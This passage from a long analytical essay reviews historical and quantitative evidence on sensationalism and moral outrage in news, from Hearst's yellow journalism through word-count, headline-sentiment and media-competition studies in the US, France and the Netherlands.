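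Those figures show that the newspapers sold, but not which of their features attracted buyers. Price, staff, comics and pictures all changed within about two years, and then a war began close to Florida. Campbell (2018), in *Hearst, Ted Cruz, and the myth of war-mongering 'yellow journalism'*, lists the features of the genre as large headlines, lavish illustration, experimental layouts, a wide mix of topics, anonymous sources and constant self-promotion, notably through crusades against monopolies and corrupt city governments. Most of these features concern presentation, but the crusades involved moral outrage, some of it deserved. Baldasty credits newspapers of the period with investigating crowded tenements, mental institutions and meat-packing plants.

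### Whether the yellow press started a war

Cuban rebels had been fighting Spanish rule since 1895. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing 266 people, and in April the United States declared war on Spain. Many people have since blamed the yellow press for the war. Campbell wrote his 2018 piece because Senator Ted Cruz had just said that Hearst "got America into the Spanish-American War", and that today's technology companies have power Hearst could never have imagined. The claim also appears in scholarly work. Wilkerson's *Public Opinion and the Spanish-American War* (1932) is subtitled "A Study in War Propaganda", and *History of Newspapers* still repeats the story as fact. Hearst encouraged the claim himself, writing in September 1898 that newspapers "declare wars", a boast that opens the historical essay *Let's make war*.

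Journalism historian W. Joseph Campbell argues that if headlines had led the United States into the Spanish-American War, the officials who made the decision should have left some trace of that influence. He found almost none in cabinet members' diaries or diplomats' private letters, which rarely mention the yellow papers and describe them as a nuisance when they do. Hearst owned three newspapers in a country with more than 2,000 dailies, and small-town editors often mocked or ignored the New York papers. Campbell attributes the war to a deadlock in which the Cuban rebels would accept only independence, Spain refused it, and the American government lost patience. Spain had also forced rural Cubans into garrison towns, where tens of thousands died of hunger and disease.

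This is good evidence against the simplest story, that President McKinley took his lead from Hearst. It is weaker evidence against indirect influence, since a president can feel pressure from voters and Congress without writing down which newspapers they read. Hamilton, Coleman and colleagues (2006), in *An enabling environment*, used quantitative methods to look for that kind of influence. They too concluded that the yellow press didn't start the war, but they found that sensational and conservative newspapers together created conditions that made going to war easier. If conservative papers contributed, sensationalism can't be the whole explanation. The press was also the only place where *1898* (2003), a study that drew on 41 American newspapers and the McKinley administration's documents, found a coherent case against the war.

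The best-known evidence against Hearst is a telegram. In 1901 the reporter James Creelman wrote that the artist Frederic Remington had cabled from Havana in 1897 to say there would be no war, and that Hearst had replied, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." In *Not Likely Sent*, Campbell (2000) gives several reasons to doubt this story. Creelman was in Europe at the time and never explained how he knew. Nobody has found the telegrams, and Spanish censors would probably have stopped them. Remington's travelling companion wrote home at length about why Remington left and didn't mention the exchange. Cuba was also already at war, which was why Hearst had sent them.

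Lawrence (2019), in *You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war*, a self-published reply, argues that the exchange took place and that Creelman heard about it from Hearst. Lawrence also shows that in December 1896 Hearst asked every state governor how many volunteers his state could supply for a foreign war, which counts against Campbell's view that the *Journal* wasn't campaigning for American intervention at the time. Lawrence makes a better case about what Hearst wanted than about the telegram, for which Creelman is still the only source. Evidence that Hearst wanted a war doesn't show that he caused it.

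Hearst's undisputed telegrams are more useful for the history of outrage. After the *Maine* exploded, he cabled Creelman, by then his correspondent in London, that the "Maine is great thing" and told him to rouse the paper's other reporters in Europe. He complained that the *World* and the *Herald* were printing good foreign interviews, and that the *World* had someone in Madrid asking about mines in the harbour, so the *Journal* needed something to match it. The cables show a publisher watching his rivals day by day and pushing his staff toward the story of the moment. John and Silberstein-Loeb think that coverage of this war was bigoted but "in no obvious sense" market-driven, and they blame the arrangements news agencies used to protect themselves from competition. They may be right about agency dispatches, but their explanation fits Hearst's cables much less well.

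The anger in the coverage also had real causes. Although *American Heritage* notes that correspondents reported pitched battles that never happened, people did die in the garrison towns. The *World* declared Spain "inescapably responsible" for the *Maine* just after a naval court found that a mine had probably sunk the ship. The court named no culprit, and experts still disagree about the cause. A count of angry words in the papers of 1898 would therefore reflect both Hearst's methods and Spain's conduct in Cuba.

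### Selling restraint

The *New York Times* grew in the same city and years with nearly the opposite approach. When Adolph Ochs took it over in August 1896, it was printing 18,900 copies a day and more than half came back unsold, according to WEHD's *Adolph Simon Ochs*. Ochs adopted the slogan "All the News That's Fit to Print", and his editors played down sensational stories and marketed the paper as the more highbrow choice. In 1898 he cut the price from three cents to one. Within a year, paid circulation rose from 26,000 to 76,000 and advertising space grew by nearly 40%, according to *The New York Times Company*. By 1921 the paper sold well over 300,000 copies a day.

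The *Times*'s circulation tripled only after Ochs cut the price by two thirds, so its growth is no clearer evidence that restraint attracted readers than the *Journal*'s growth is that sensationalism did. Even then, its circulation was only 76,000, less than a tenth of the *Journal*'s wartime sales. But Ochs didn't need to match Hearst's circulation because, as Baldasty explains, advertisers paid more to reach wealthier readers. Competition for readers therefore pushed the two papers in different directions, and both made money.

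Under Ochs, the *Times* avoided sensationalism but kept its politics. Popular histories quote his promise to give the news "without fear or favor", but Schudson points out that they leave out the next paragraph, which commits the paper to sound money, low taxes and limited government. In 1896 Ochs and his top editors marched in a parade for the breakaway Gold Democrats.

Journalists were also beginning to hold each other to rules. Under what Schudson calls the objectivity norm, a reporter should separate facts from values, represent each leading side of a political dispute fairly, and write in a cool tone, all of which works against outrage. Some historians attribute the norm to the market, since a paper that offends neither party can sell to supporters of both. Schudson thinks this doesn't explain why journalists came to see neutrality as a duty, because publishers could have practised it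 for profit without preaching it. He traces the norm to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when reporters wanted an identity separate from the parties and editors needed rules to train and control much larger staffs. Pulitzer himself campaigned for a school of journalism, which opened at Columbia University in 1912, a year after his death.

If Schudson is right, the market alone can't explain what newspapers printed in the twentieth century, because editors had professional reasons to turn down some stories that would have sold.

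### The British popular press

Cheap daily newspapers came later to Britain, largely because of taxes rather than readers' tastes. Early in the nineteenth century, Parliament taxed newsprint and newspaper advertisements heavily to limit the spread of subversive ideas, as John and Silberstein-Loeb describe. The taxes protected established papers such as *The Times* of London by keeping out new competitors. After Parliament abolished the taxes in the middle of the century, big-city papers grew quickly, and the critic Matthew Arnold soon complained about a "new journalism" that he found superficial. By the 1890s Alfred Harmsworth was making good money from the mass-circulation *Daily Mail*. John and Silberstein-Loeb judge that British coverage of the Boer War was as bigoted as American coverage of the war with Spain.

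The British had been buying murder ballads for three centuries by then, so the timing depended on the law rather than on a new appetite. Britain was also slower to develop the American style of professional restraint. American reporters routinely used interviews by the 1880s, but British journalists began to accept them only after 1900.

### Why famous cases make a poor trend line

The appetite for sensational news and the commercial response to it are both much older than any ranking algorithm. Waldis's pamphlet shows that people were writing sensational crime stories in 1551, and by 1835 the *Sun*'s early sales had proved that a publisher could build a business on them. Historians remember the *Sun*, the *Herald* and the *Journal* because they were extreme, but even an extreme example can establish that something existed by a certain date.

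The same cases are almost no evidence of whether the news as a whole became more sensational. The United States had 65 daily newspapers in 1830, by Macmillan's count, and more than 2,000 by 1898. Even if the typical paper hadn't changed in that time, the most lurid of 2,000 papers would very likely be more lurid than the most lurid of 65, simply because there were more of them. A history that followed only the most notorious papers would then show a steady rise in sensationalism that the ordinary reader never experienced. American Heritage describes the sensational papers of the 1890s as a minority of the press, and most of the best-known ones were in New York.

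Different kinds of outrage didn't rise and fall together either. Gentzkow and colleagues found that charged language in political coverage declined after 1870, as Pulitzer and Hearst were building their circulations. To find a trend, researchers have to apply the same measure to ordinary papers in every decade, including their articles on routine subjects such as egg farming.

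## Measurements of news language over two centuries

Digital archives let researchers search millions of ordinary newspaper pages for the same words in every decade. This avoids the bias toward famous papers, but words change meaning over time. Newser's *How the Words We Use Changed Over 200 Years* describes a study that searched two centuries of text for 907 words and found a long decline in positive language. The linguist Mark Liberman objected that "awesome", for example, used to mean "daunting" and now means "excellent". Counting it as a positive word in a passage from 1850 would therefore be a mistake.

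Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing words that have kept their meaning, using software to estimate a word's tone from the words around it, or comparing how newspapers covered similar events in different years. Each method leaves some errors, which matter most in studies that cover long periods.

### Party invective after 1870

Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin first collected the stated politics of daily newspapers in 152 large American cities. The share of political dailies that called themselves independent rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920. The 1920 figure is 40% without the papers that directories listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Until 1910, most of the growth came from papers founded as independent, which outnumbered net conversions of existing papers by about three to one.

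A newspaper's political label for itself is weak evidence, because a newspaper can call itself independent and still favour a party. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2024) quotes a 1928 complaint that newspapers always answer "independent" to questionnaires about their politics.

Gentzkow and colleagues also counted words. Papers used "slander" to dismiss accusations against their own side. Its frequency relative to the neutral word "January" fell by 60%, from about 1/12 in the 1850s to about 1/30 by the 1920s. Use of "honest", a word papers chose to defend their own politicians, fell by about half between the late nineteenth century and the 1920s.

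The trends looked similar when the researchers divided by the number of words beginning with "politic" instead of by "January", which suggests that a drop in political coverage doesn't explain them. Other problems are harder to dismiss. The archive held only ten to fifty papers in any year, nearly all from small towns, so the counts provide little evidence about New York's circulation war of the 1890s. The search also counted pages, so a page that used the word "slander" ten times counted once. "Honest" had become rarer in books about half a century earlier, so part of its decline in newspapers could be a general change of style that reached them late.

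The comparison of two scandals is more convincing. In September 1872 the New York *Sun* reported that a congressman had used cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railroad construction company, to reward fellow politicians, nearly all of them Republicans. In articles from those first weeks, Republican papers that supported President Grant averaged about 1.6 uses of "lie" or a synonym in the first two paragraphs, compared with about 0.3 in Democratic and anti-Grant papers. An Albany paper wrote that the libel "was invented by knaves but it is retailed by fools". Fifty years later, in the Teapot Dome scandal, the interior secretary approved leases of naval oil reserves to two companies whose heads lent him money at about the same time. Gentzkow and colleagues found almost no use of "lie" in the coverage.

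The two scandals differ in ways that make this result more likely. Crédit Mobilier broke during a presidential campaign, while Teapot Dome in 1922 was still a story about leases and gave people little to call a lie. But the study also covered 381 articles from one week in January 1924, when the loans became public, and those were just as restrained.

The papers could be partisan even when their language was restrained. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the oil leases in the first weeks of the story. Hirano and Snyder measured this kind of partisanship by comparing how much coverage Democratic and Republican papers gave to each party's people and events. In a sample of 414 long-lived papers, partisan differences in coverage shrank gradually from 1880 to 1980, by nearly as much after 1920 as before. They found no increase through 2018, although the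 sample has fewer papers after 1980 and leaves out cable television and news websites. Differences in tone faded earlier than differences in the amount of coverage, but they based this finding on a small set of terms.

Hirano and Snyder also tested some popular explanations for the decline. Growth in population and wealth accounted for only a small part of it, and the spread of radio and television had no significant relationship with it. The first result fits poorly with the economic model in which bigger markets free a newspaper from its party, though population and wealth are only rough proxies for what a paper could earn.

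All these measures concern partisanship, and the word counts come closest to measuring out-group hostility. None of them covers crime reporting, so they can't show whether the news became less sensational.

### Gloomier local papers from the 1970s

The largest study, *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* (van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, 2024), covers about 200 million pages from 13,000 American local newspapers. Its aim was to measure economic optimism since 1850, but it also measured the general tone of the news.

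For the economic measure, the researchers' software positions each word by the words that tend to appear near it, so words with similar uses end up close together. The researchers chose a few seed words, such as "boom" and "prosperity" for good news and "recession" and "layoff" for bad. The software scores other words by their closeness to each group, and scores a page by how closely its language matches the positive or negative words.

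The general tone of the news has become more negative since about 1980, according to the team's slides, or since the 1970s, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. According to the abstract of *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, coverage became more negative in every state over the past half-century, so a few unusual places can't explain the trend. The team attributes the trend to the newspapers' overall tone, not their economic coverage.

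The scoring has some odd errors. "Apprehensive" and "adamant" are among the most positive economic words, perhaps because people feel apprehensive and confident about the same kinds of things. "Executrix", a woman who settles a dead person's estate, is among the most negative. To stop any era from dominating, the team drew a billion words at random from each five-year period, but this doesn't correct for changes in a word's meaning over time, for example between 1870 and 1970.

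I would guess that changes in the mix of articles are a more serious threat to these measurements, and better word scores can't fix that. A local paper that dropped its wedding notices and harvest suppers would score as gloomier even if its reporters wrote everything else exactly as before.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that newspapers turned to negative news because they faced more competition, but they present this as a natural expectation and don't test it. Zhang (2024), who discussed the paper at a conference in Singapore, pointed out that many local newspapers have closed in the past two decades. The remaining papers may have fewer local rivals but more competition from television and the web, so it isn't clear whether competition rose or fell.

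Coverage in the *New York Times* seems to have become more positive for roughly two decades while coverage in local papers became more negative. *News Sentiment as Leading Indicators for Recessions* (2018) summarises earlier research which found that the *Times* was fairly negative from the 1960s to the early 1970s, became more positive through the 1990s, and then turned negative again. The comparison with local papers is loose because the methods differ.

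### Bad news in a century of stock-market columns

Financial news offers a rough test of the competition explanation, because investors had few sources of news about Wall Street for most of the twentieth century and many more after cable television and the internet arrived. García (2018), in *The kinks of financial journalism*, collected 76,537 market columns published in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1905 and 2005. He counted positive and negative words using a dictionary made for finance, then compared the balance between them with that day's change in the Dow Jones index. This let him estimate how much negative language a loss of a given size produced.

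Losses affected the columns much more than gains did. The tone was about 0.4 standard deviations worse for a day's fall of 3% than for one of 1%, but only a little over 0.1 better for a rise of 3% than for one of 1%. The pattern held in all four periods that García compared. The table gives the change in tone, in standard deviations, for each percentage point the market moved beyond 1%.

| Period | Further fall | Further rise |
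|---|---|---|
| 1905–1930 | 0.241 | 0.024 |
| 1931–1955 | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| 1956–1980 | 0.286 | 0.094 |
| 1981–2005 | 0.236 | 0.116 |

If competition had pushed these journalists to dwell on losses, the gap between the columns should have widened after 1980. It looks slightly narrower, though that may be noise. García concludes that readers want this emphasis, but he calls the inference indirect. The journalists' own caution would also explain the emphasis. He quotes the *Financial Times* columnist John Authers as saying that journalists are much more afraid of encouraging readers to buy before a loss than of making them miss a gain.

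The study can't show whether the columns became gloomier overall, because García's equations include a smooth time trend that absorbs any slow change in tone over the century. His results count against the idea that competition made financial journalists react more strongly to bad news, but they don't rule out that competition affected the general tone of local papers.

### Angrier headlines since 2000

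Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, used language models to label 23 million headlines that 47 popular American outlets published between 2000 and 2019. The share of headlines labelled angry rose by 104% and the share labelled fearful by 150%, while the share labelled neutral fell by 30%. Average sentiment became more negative in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

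Individual emotion labels are unreliable. The model matched the human label on 39% of test headlines, compared with about 14% for guessing, and people agreed with each other 36% of the time. Averaging over a million headlines a year cancels out random mistakes, and it recovered most trends in a simulation by Rozado and colleagues. But the simulation assumed that the model's error rates stayed the same every year. If the news shifted toward subjects that the model tends to mislabel as angry, a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

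The data for the early years are also sparse, and some of the outlets, such as Breitbart, didn't exist in 2000. The 18 outlets with headlines from every year show similar trends, so new outlets probably don't explain the result. But those 18 come from a list of outlets that were popular in 2019, so a paper that kept its headlines calm and lost its readers could be missing from the data.

The anger label doesn't identify who is angry or at whom, so a 104% increase in angry headlines doesn't show that moral outrage doubled. Rozado and colleagues similarly note that a headline can count as negative whether it describes a prime minister as selfish or as a victim of defamation. Online headlines also took on new forms in these years, which may have changed the labels without any change in the reporting.

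*How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (2023) holds the subject constant by following reports of one kind of event since 1900. In headlines, the fear score rose from about 0.5 in 1900–1979 to nearly 0.8 in the most recent period. Anger fell from about 0.35 to just under 0.1, although that trend is less clear. The emotional mix in the articles stayed fairly constant. Crowd accidents are an unusual subject, but these results are a reason not to assume that articles have changed as much as their headlines, or that fear and anger rise together.

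The trend may also differ between countries. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) found that positive language became more common in recent periods, while negative language increased slightly, particularly in headlines. Neutral language seems to have declined in both Croatian and U.S. news, but Croatian news did not share the overall U.S. shift toward negativity.

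### Allowing for the state of the economy

News can become more negative because events get worse. Economists can check this for economic news by comparing its tone with official statistics. In *Is the economic news becoming more negative*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Harris and Sojourner (2024) used an index of news tone from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They estimated how the index depended on economic growth, inflation, unemployment and share prices between 1988 and 2016, when those four variables predicted it well.

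From 2018 the news was more negative than this relationship predicted, and the gap grew markedly from 2021. On average, inflation would have had to be two percentage points higher, or growth three points lower, to account for the tone of the news in 2018–2023. The gap then closed, and in the last two quarters of the data the news was slightly more positive than predicted.

The prediction is weakest for the pandemic period. Inflation in 2022 was higher than at any time between 1988 and 2016, so the prediction extends the relationship beyond the conditions it was based on. People may also stay angry about high prices after inflation has slowed, which the four variables might miss. Harris and Sojourner don't know whether the news made consumers gloomy or followed their gloom.

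Rocha's *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (2026) examined the same index without adjusting for the economy and found that average tone in 24 newspapers was broadly stable from 1980 to 2025. This is compatible with the Brookings result, because tone can stay level while economic conditions improve. It also fits the finding by van Binsbergen and colleagues that the decline in local papers' tone did not come from economic news.

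Rocha found that since 2009, positive or negative spells in the news have become more likely to continue over weeks and months. But the tendency of daily swings to reverse weakened most between 1996 and 2008, before the period that Rocha associates with social media. The index also doesn't fully control for changes in word meaning or in the number of articles. If papers published more articles per day in later years, that alone would make the daily average less noisy and the spells look longer.

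### How the trends fit together

These measurements don't combine into a single rising line.

| What the researchers measured | Where | Period | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan invective ("slander") | Mostly small-town US papers | 1850s–1920s | Down |
| Partisan differences in coverage | Long-lived US papers | 1880–1980 | Down |
| Stronger reaction to losses than to gains | Two national papers' market columns | 1905–2005 | Roughly steady |
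| General negativity | US local papers | Since the 1970s | Up |
| Negativity of economic news | 24 US papers | 1980–2025 | Roughly steady |
| Anger and fear in headlines | 47 US outlets | 2000–2019 | Up |

The clearest decline is in partisan invective, and the clearest increases are in general negativity and the emotion of headlines. The low level of party abuse in mid-twentieth-century newspapers was fairly new at the time, so a person who remembered only those newspapers might mistake the recent increases for a departure from a long-standing norm.

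None of the series measures moral outrage directly. The two closest are the count of "slander" and the share of angry headlines, but they are about eighty years apart and have no common scale. They can't show whether the headlines of 2019 were angrier than those of 1872, and the Albany editor's language about knaves and fools is a reason not to assume they were.

### Whether the timing implicates social media

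Local newspapers had been growing more negative for decades before Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, so ranked feeds can't have started that trend, though they could have accelerated it.

The best evidence for an acceleration comes from Rozado and colleagues, who tested for a change in the trend at 2010 and found one in both sentiment and anger. They note that Facebook added its like button and Twitter its retweet button in 2009, and that publishers began testing dozens of versions of a headline in the early 2010s. They suggest that outlets learned from these tests that negative headlines attracted more readers, but describe this as speculation.

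The test compares the years before and after one chosen date, so a significant result at 2010 doesn't show that 2010 fits better than 2008 or 2012. Rozado and colleagues acknowledge that having only twenty yearly averages makes the break uncertain. They also describe angry headlines as rising since at least 2008, before the like button existed.

Other measures changed at other times. Economic conditions explained the tone of economic news until 2016, seven years after likes began to affect what Facebook users saw. *United States Politicians' Tone Became More Negative with 2016 Primary Campaigns* (2022) analysed politicians' quotes in online news and found that negative language declined steadily for the first six and a half years of Barack Obama's presidency, then jumped in June 2015, when Donald Trump began his campaign, and stayed high. A change in feeds is a poor explanation for a jump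 in that month. Journalists' choice of quotes may have contributed, but some of the later hostility in political news probably came from the politicians.

These dates don't rule out social media as a cause either. Publishers may have needed years to learn what did well in the feeds, and an effect that builds slowly could fit almost any date. The 2010 break is therefore also poor evidence that the feeds caused the change, especially since the financial crisis and the collapse of print advertising happened at around the same time. Comparing outlets that depended heavily on Facebook for readers with similar outlets that didn't would be more informative than looking for another turning point.

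Even if social media made headlines angrier after 2010, engagement-based ranking may not have been the cause. Publishers could test headlines for clicks on their own home pages. Until Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016, any effect of retweets came mostly from users sharing posts.

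## Studies of competition among newspapers and broadcasters

Competition is an obvious explanation for why news became gloomier and angrier before social media. Researchers can test it by studying how existing newspapers or broadcasters responded when a new competitor arrived. Long-term trends in newspaper language can't test it, because too much else changed over the same decades. Economists have studied the arrival of new competitors among local newspapers, and communication researchers have done the same for Dutch television news. Most of these studies measure something other than outrage. The main exception, a count of outrage in American opinion media, doesn't test the effect of competition.

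### When a town gets another newspaper

Publishers start newspapers where they expect to find readers and advertisers, so towns with two papers differ from towns with one in ways that have nothing to do with competition. To address this, Cagé (2019), in *Media competition, information provision and political participation*, followed French local dailies from 1944 to 2014. After each new paper's launch, the study compares existing papers in the same *département*, an area roughly like an American county, with papers in similar départements where no paper launched in the same years. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. Publishers may still have foreseen changes that the earlier trends didn't reveal, but this is a much stronger design than a simple comparison of towns.

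*Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (Cagé, 2017) reports that competition from the new papers reduced existing papers' circulation by nearly 20%, their revenue by about 40%, and the number of journalists they employed by 19–35%. For a paper with the average staff of 59, that means 11 to 21 fewer journalists. The total number of journalists in the département didn't rise. Cagé has anecdotal evidence that some journalists moved to the new paper and covered the same events there.

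Reporting is a fixed cost. Sending a reporter to a council meeting costs the same whether 10,000 people read the story or 50,000 do, so a paper that loses readers can afford fewer reporters.

Cagé also classified the articles these papers published between 2005 and 2012. An additional competitor reduced the share of hard news by 9–13% and the amount by 25–32%. Hard news took up about a third of a typical paper, so its share would have fallen to 29% or 30%. Most of the loss in hard news therefore came from papers getting thinner, and the rest from editors changing the mix.

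These effects were strongest in départements where readers were most alike, and newsrooms there shrank by half. If everyone wants much the same paper, a second one can only take readers from the first. In a more varied population it can find readers of its own, and Cagé found little effect there. In a 2014 draft, the loss of hard news came from départements where few people voted for the far left or the far right, so competition for politically extreme readers doesn't seem to have pushed these papers away from public affairs.

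Cagé found that each additional newspaper reduced turnout in mayoral elections by about 0.3 percentage points, and suggested that growing media competition could explain a significant part of the long decline in French turnout. Studies of Italy and the United States found the opposite effect, which makes her result hard to generalize. In *Meet the Press*, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014) found that new papers in Italian cities raised turnout in municipal elections, and that the effect was not limited to a city's first paper. A 2013 version of the study put the increase at 0.45 points. In the United States, *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2009) found an increase of about 0.3 points per newspaper between 1869 and 2004, mostly from the first paper in a market.

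Cagé suggests that the results differ because Italian readers may have had more varied tastes, so new papers there reached people who hadn't been reading one. That's plausible, since total readership per person rose in Italy. But if so, the effect of competition depends on the audience, and a French result can't be applied to other media without knowing who their audiences are.

### Rivals that take different sides

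A new newspaper can also affect which political views are available to readers. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2012) studied American newspaper markets in 1924. They found that households preferred papers that shared their politics, and that publishers used party affiliation to set their papers apart from competitors. Their model implies that competition increases ideological diversity, but that the market still supplies less diversity than would be best.

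This supports the part of the economic theory in which rival papers move apart to avoid competing for the same readers, but it doesn't show that they move to extremes. If somebody starts a Democratic paper in a town with one Republican paper, the town has more diversity even if the Republican paper doesn't change. A polite Democratic paper adds as much diversity as an abusive one. Partisan invective was declining in American newspapers during this period.

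### What television did to local newspapers

Television was a different kind of competitor, because it offered national news and entertainment but very little local reporting. Its spread across the United States created a natural experiment. From September 1948 to April 1952, the Federal Communications Commission granted no new television licences while it dealt with interference between stations and other technical problems. Some mid-sized markets had received television just before this freeze, while similar ones had to wait until it ended.

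Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2020), in *Media Competition and News Diets*, used the freeze to estimate television's effect on newspapers. For 102 evening papers, they counted the stories in four issues a year from 1946 to 1955. The average issue had about 120 stories. When television arrived, the papers printed about eight fewer per issue (6.6%). About six of those eight were local stories by the papers' own staff, which fell by 10.1%. They found no clear change in national stories from the wire services.

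Newspapers cut local reporting even though it gave readers something television didn't. Angelucci and colleagues attribute this to how newspapers paid for local reporting. They sold it in a bundle with national news, and the bundle was worth less once people could get national news elsewhere. Evening papers lost 3.4% of their circulation and 3.9% of their national advertising. Wire stories cost nothing extra to print, so local reporting was the obvious place to save money.

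How newspapers respond to competition seems to depend on the competitor. Angelucci and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by George and Waldfogel, which found that local papers assigned a larger share of their reporters to local news when the *New York Times* expanded into their cities. The local papers could concentrate on what the *Times* lacked, perhaps because it had not reduced their readership as television had.

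In the 2024 version of the study, the arrival of television also made a county's votes for Congress resemble its votes for president more closely. Angelucci and colleagues attribute this to people getting more national and less local political news. That shift may have made voters more consistent partisans, although people can vote consistently for one party without disliking the other's supporters.

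None of these newspaper studies measures outrage. The television study counts a calm report on a school budget and a furious one the same way, as one local story each. The closest measure of sensational presentation is the number of photographs, which didn't clearly change. Less hard news doesn't necessarily mean more sensational news, because Cagé's soft news includes sport and fashion. A paper with fewer local reporters might print less moral outrage if the stories it loses are those that expose local corruption.

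### Dutch television news after the monopoly

Researchers have measured sensationalism itself in television news. The public broadcaster NOS was the only provider of television news in the Netherlands until 1989, when the commercial broadcaster RTL started a rival programme. From the end of 1995 the number of general channels rose from four to nine, and in 1999 another commercial broadcaster, SBS, launched a news programme that aired just before the other two.

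*News in an Age of Competition* (Hendriks Vettehen, Nuijten and Beentjes, 2005) compared 698 news items from March 1995 and March 2001. Student coders checked each item for fifteen features. Some were subjects, such as sex, crime, disasters and terrorism, and others were presentation techniques, such as music, zooms, shaky cameras and faces filling at least a quarter of the screen. "Personalization" meant showing someone in their everyday surroundings or telling their own story.

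Eight of the fifteen features became more sensational. The table shows the main results. The last column gives the average of the published percentages for NOS and RTL, weighted by number of items and excluding SBS.

| Share of items with | 1995 | 2001, all three programmes | 2001, NOS and RTL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups | 7% | 25% | 22% |
| Personalization | 4% | 15% | 11% |
| Zooming in | 17% | 29% | 28% |
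| Members of the public speaking | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Spoken references to emotions | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| Dramatic subjects | 53% | 50% | 48% |
| Dramatic pictures | 50% | 42% | 39% |

The programmes mainly changed how they told their stories. A report on benefit cuts in 2001, for example, was more likely to include a close-up of somebody whose benefits were being cut. About half of the items already had a dramatic subject in 1995, and that share hardly changed.

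The newcomer, SBS, accounted for some of the change. Members of the public spoke in 46% of SBS items, and without SBS the share of items in which they spoke did not increase. Close-ups and zooming in, however, rose nearly as much on the two older programmes.

The public broadcaster, NOS, used more close-ups, but the share of its items on dramatic subjects fell from 56% to 45%, and its average shot got longer, from 8 seconds to nearly 11. Spoken references to emotions are the feature closest to outrage. They rose from 11% to 26% on NOS and didn't rise on RTL. But they included happiness, sadness and fear as well as anger, so these figures are weak evidence about anger.

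The evidence for some of the smaller changes is weak. Hendriks Vettehen and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. Under the usual two-sided test, three of the eight increases would not be statistically significant: dramatic sounds, references to emotions and members of the public speaking. The increases in close-ups and personalization are large enough to pass either test easily.

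*Arousing news characteristics in Dutch television news 1990-2004* (Hendriks Vettehen, Beentjes and colleagues, 2011) covers more years and programmes than the earlier study. It analysed 3,024 stories from six programmes and found increases in all six arousing features it measured. Commercial newcomers used more of these features than the public broadcaster, and existing programmes responded to the newcomers by using more of them too. The trend is therefore harder to explain as the result of adding a few sensational channels to the sample.

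### Competition and commercial funding

The Dutch market became more competitive and more commercial at the same time, so the two are hard to separate in its history, though they need not occur together. A country with many well-funded public channels would have strong competition for viewers and little dependence on advertising, while two private broadcasters that shared a country's whole audience would face less competition but depend entirely on commercial income.

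*Sensationalism in news coverage* (2020) separates them by comparing 29 channels in 14 television systems. It measures competition by how widely the audience is spread across channels:

fragmentation = 1 − sum of squared audience shares

Four channels with a quarter of the audience each give 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If one channel has 80% and two others have 10% each, fragmentation is only 0.34. The second measure is

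commercial dependence = 1 − (public channels' audience share × share of their income from public funds)

If public channels have 40% of viewers and get three quarters of their money from the state, commercial dependence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. On a scale of 0 to 100, Germany scored 90 for fragmentation and 62 for commercial dependence in 2007, while Portugal scored 79 and 77. The two measures were only weakly related across the sample, which makes the comparison possible.

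The study covers 13,444 news items from 2006 to 2008 and finds a different pattern for each kind of sensationalism.

| Kind of sensationalism | Where audiences are more fragmented | Where the system depends more on commercial income |
|---|---|---|
| Topics such as crime, disasters and celebrities | More on commercial channels, no clear change on public ones | No clear difference |
| Ordinary people in stories | Fewer on public channels, no difference on commercial ones | More |
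| Music, close-ups and visual effects | More on both | No clear difference |

Commercial channels also chose more sensational topics and showed more ordinary people than public channels did, but the two used music and visual effects about equally.

These results help explain the Dutch ones. Close-ups increased on both older Dutch programmes, as one would expect if competition encourages them everywhere. The increase in ordinary people on screen came from a new commercial channel, SBS, which fits the finding that commercial funding encourages their use. But SBS featured them nearly twice as often as RTL, which was also commercial, perhaps partly because SBS was new and needed to win viewers from established rivals.

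Competition can also push a broadcaster toward restraint. Public channels featured ordinary people less in the most competitive systems, and NOS cut back on dramatic subjects as more competitors entered its market. Adolph Ochs had done something similar with the *New York Times* a century earlier, but this strategy is easier for a public broadcaster because it doesn't depend entirely on advertising.

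The comparison covers 14 systems at one point in time, and they also differ in language, politics and journalistic tradition. Some results for storytelling and visual effects lose statistical significance if one country is left out. The list of sensational topics includes corruption and misconduct, so a programme that exposed a bribery scandal would score as more sensational than one that ignored it.

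*Crime News and its Antecedents* found that crime was the largest single topic on 21 stations in ten countries, with 17.4% of news items, ahead of politics with 12.3%. Private channels showed more crime news, even after adjusting for each country's crime rate. With the same adjustment, competition had no clear effect on the amount of crime news, but it strongly affected the format. In more competitive markets, crime stories were more likely to include violent images, dramatic sounds, music or people showing strong emotion. The share of crime stories with at least one of these features ranged from 8% on the Flemish public broadcaster to 89% on Star, a commercial channel in Turkey.

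This agrees with the Dutch finding that presentation changes more readily than subject matter. However, the crime study and the comparison of 14 systems seem to share many recordings, so their results aren't fully independent. The crime study also tests a possible link between the newspaper and television evidence: if competition leaves newsrooms with fewer journalists, they might fill the gap with crime, which is cheap to cover. Stations where each journalist produced more stories, a rough sign of a small staff, didn't show more crime, but they did rely more on interviews with victims, witnesses and others involved.

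### Outrage in opinion media before ranked feeds

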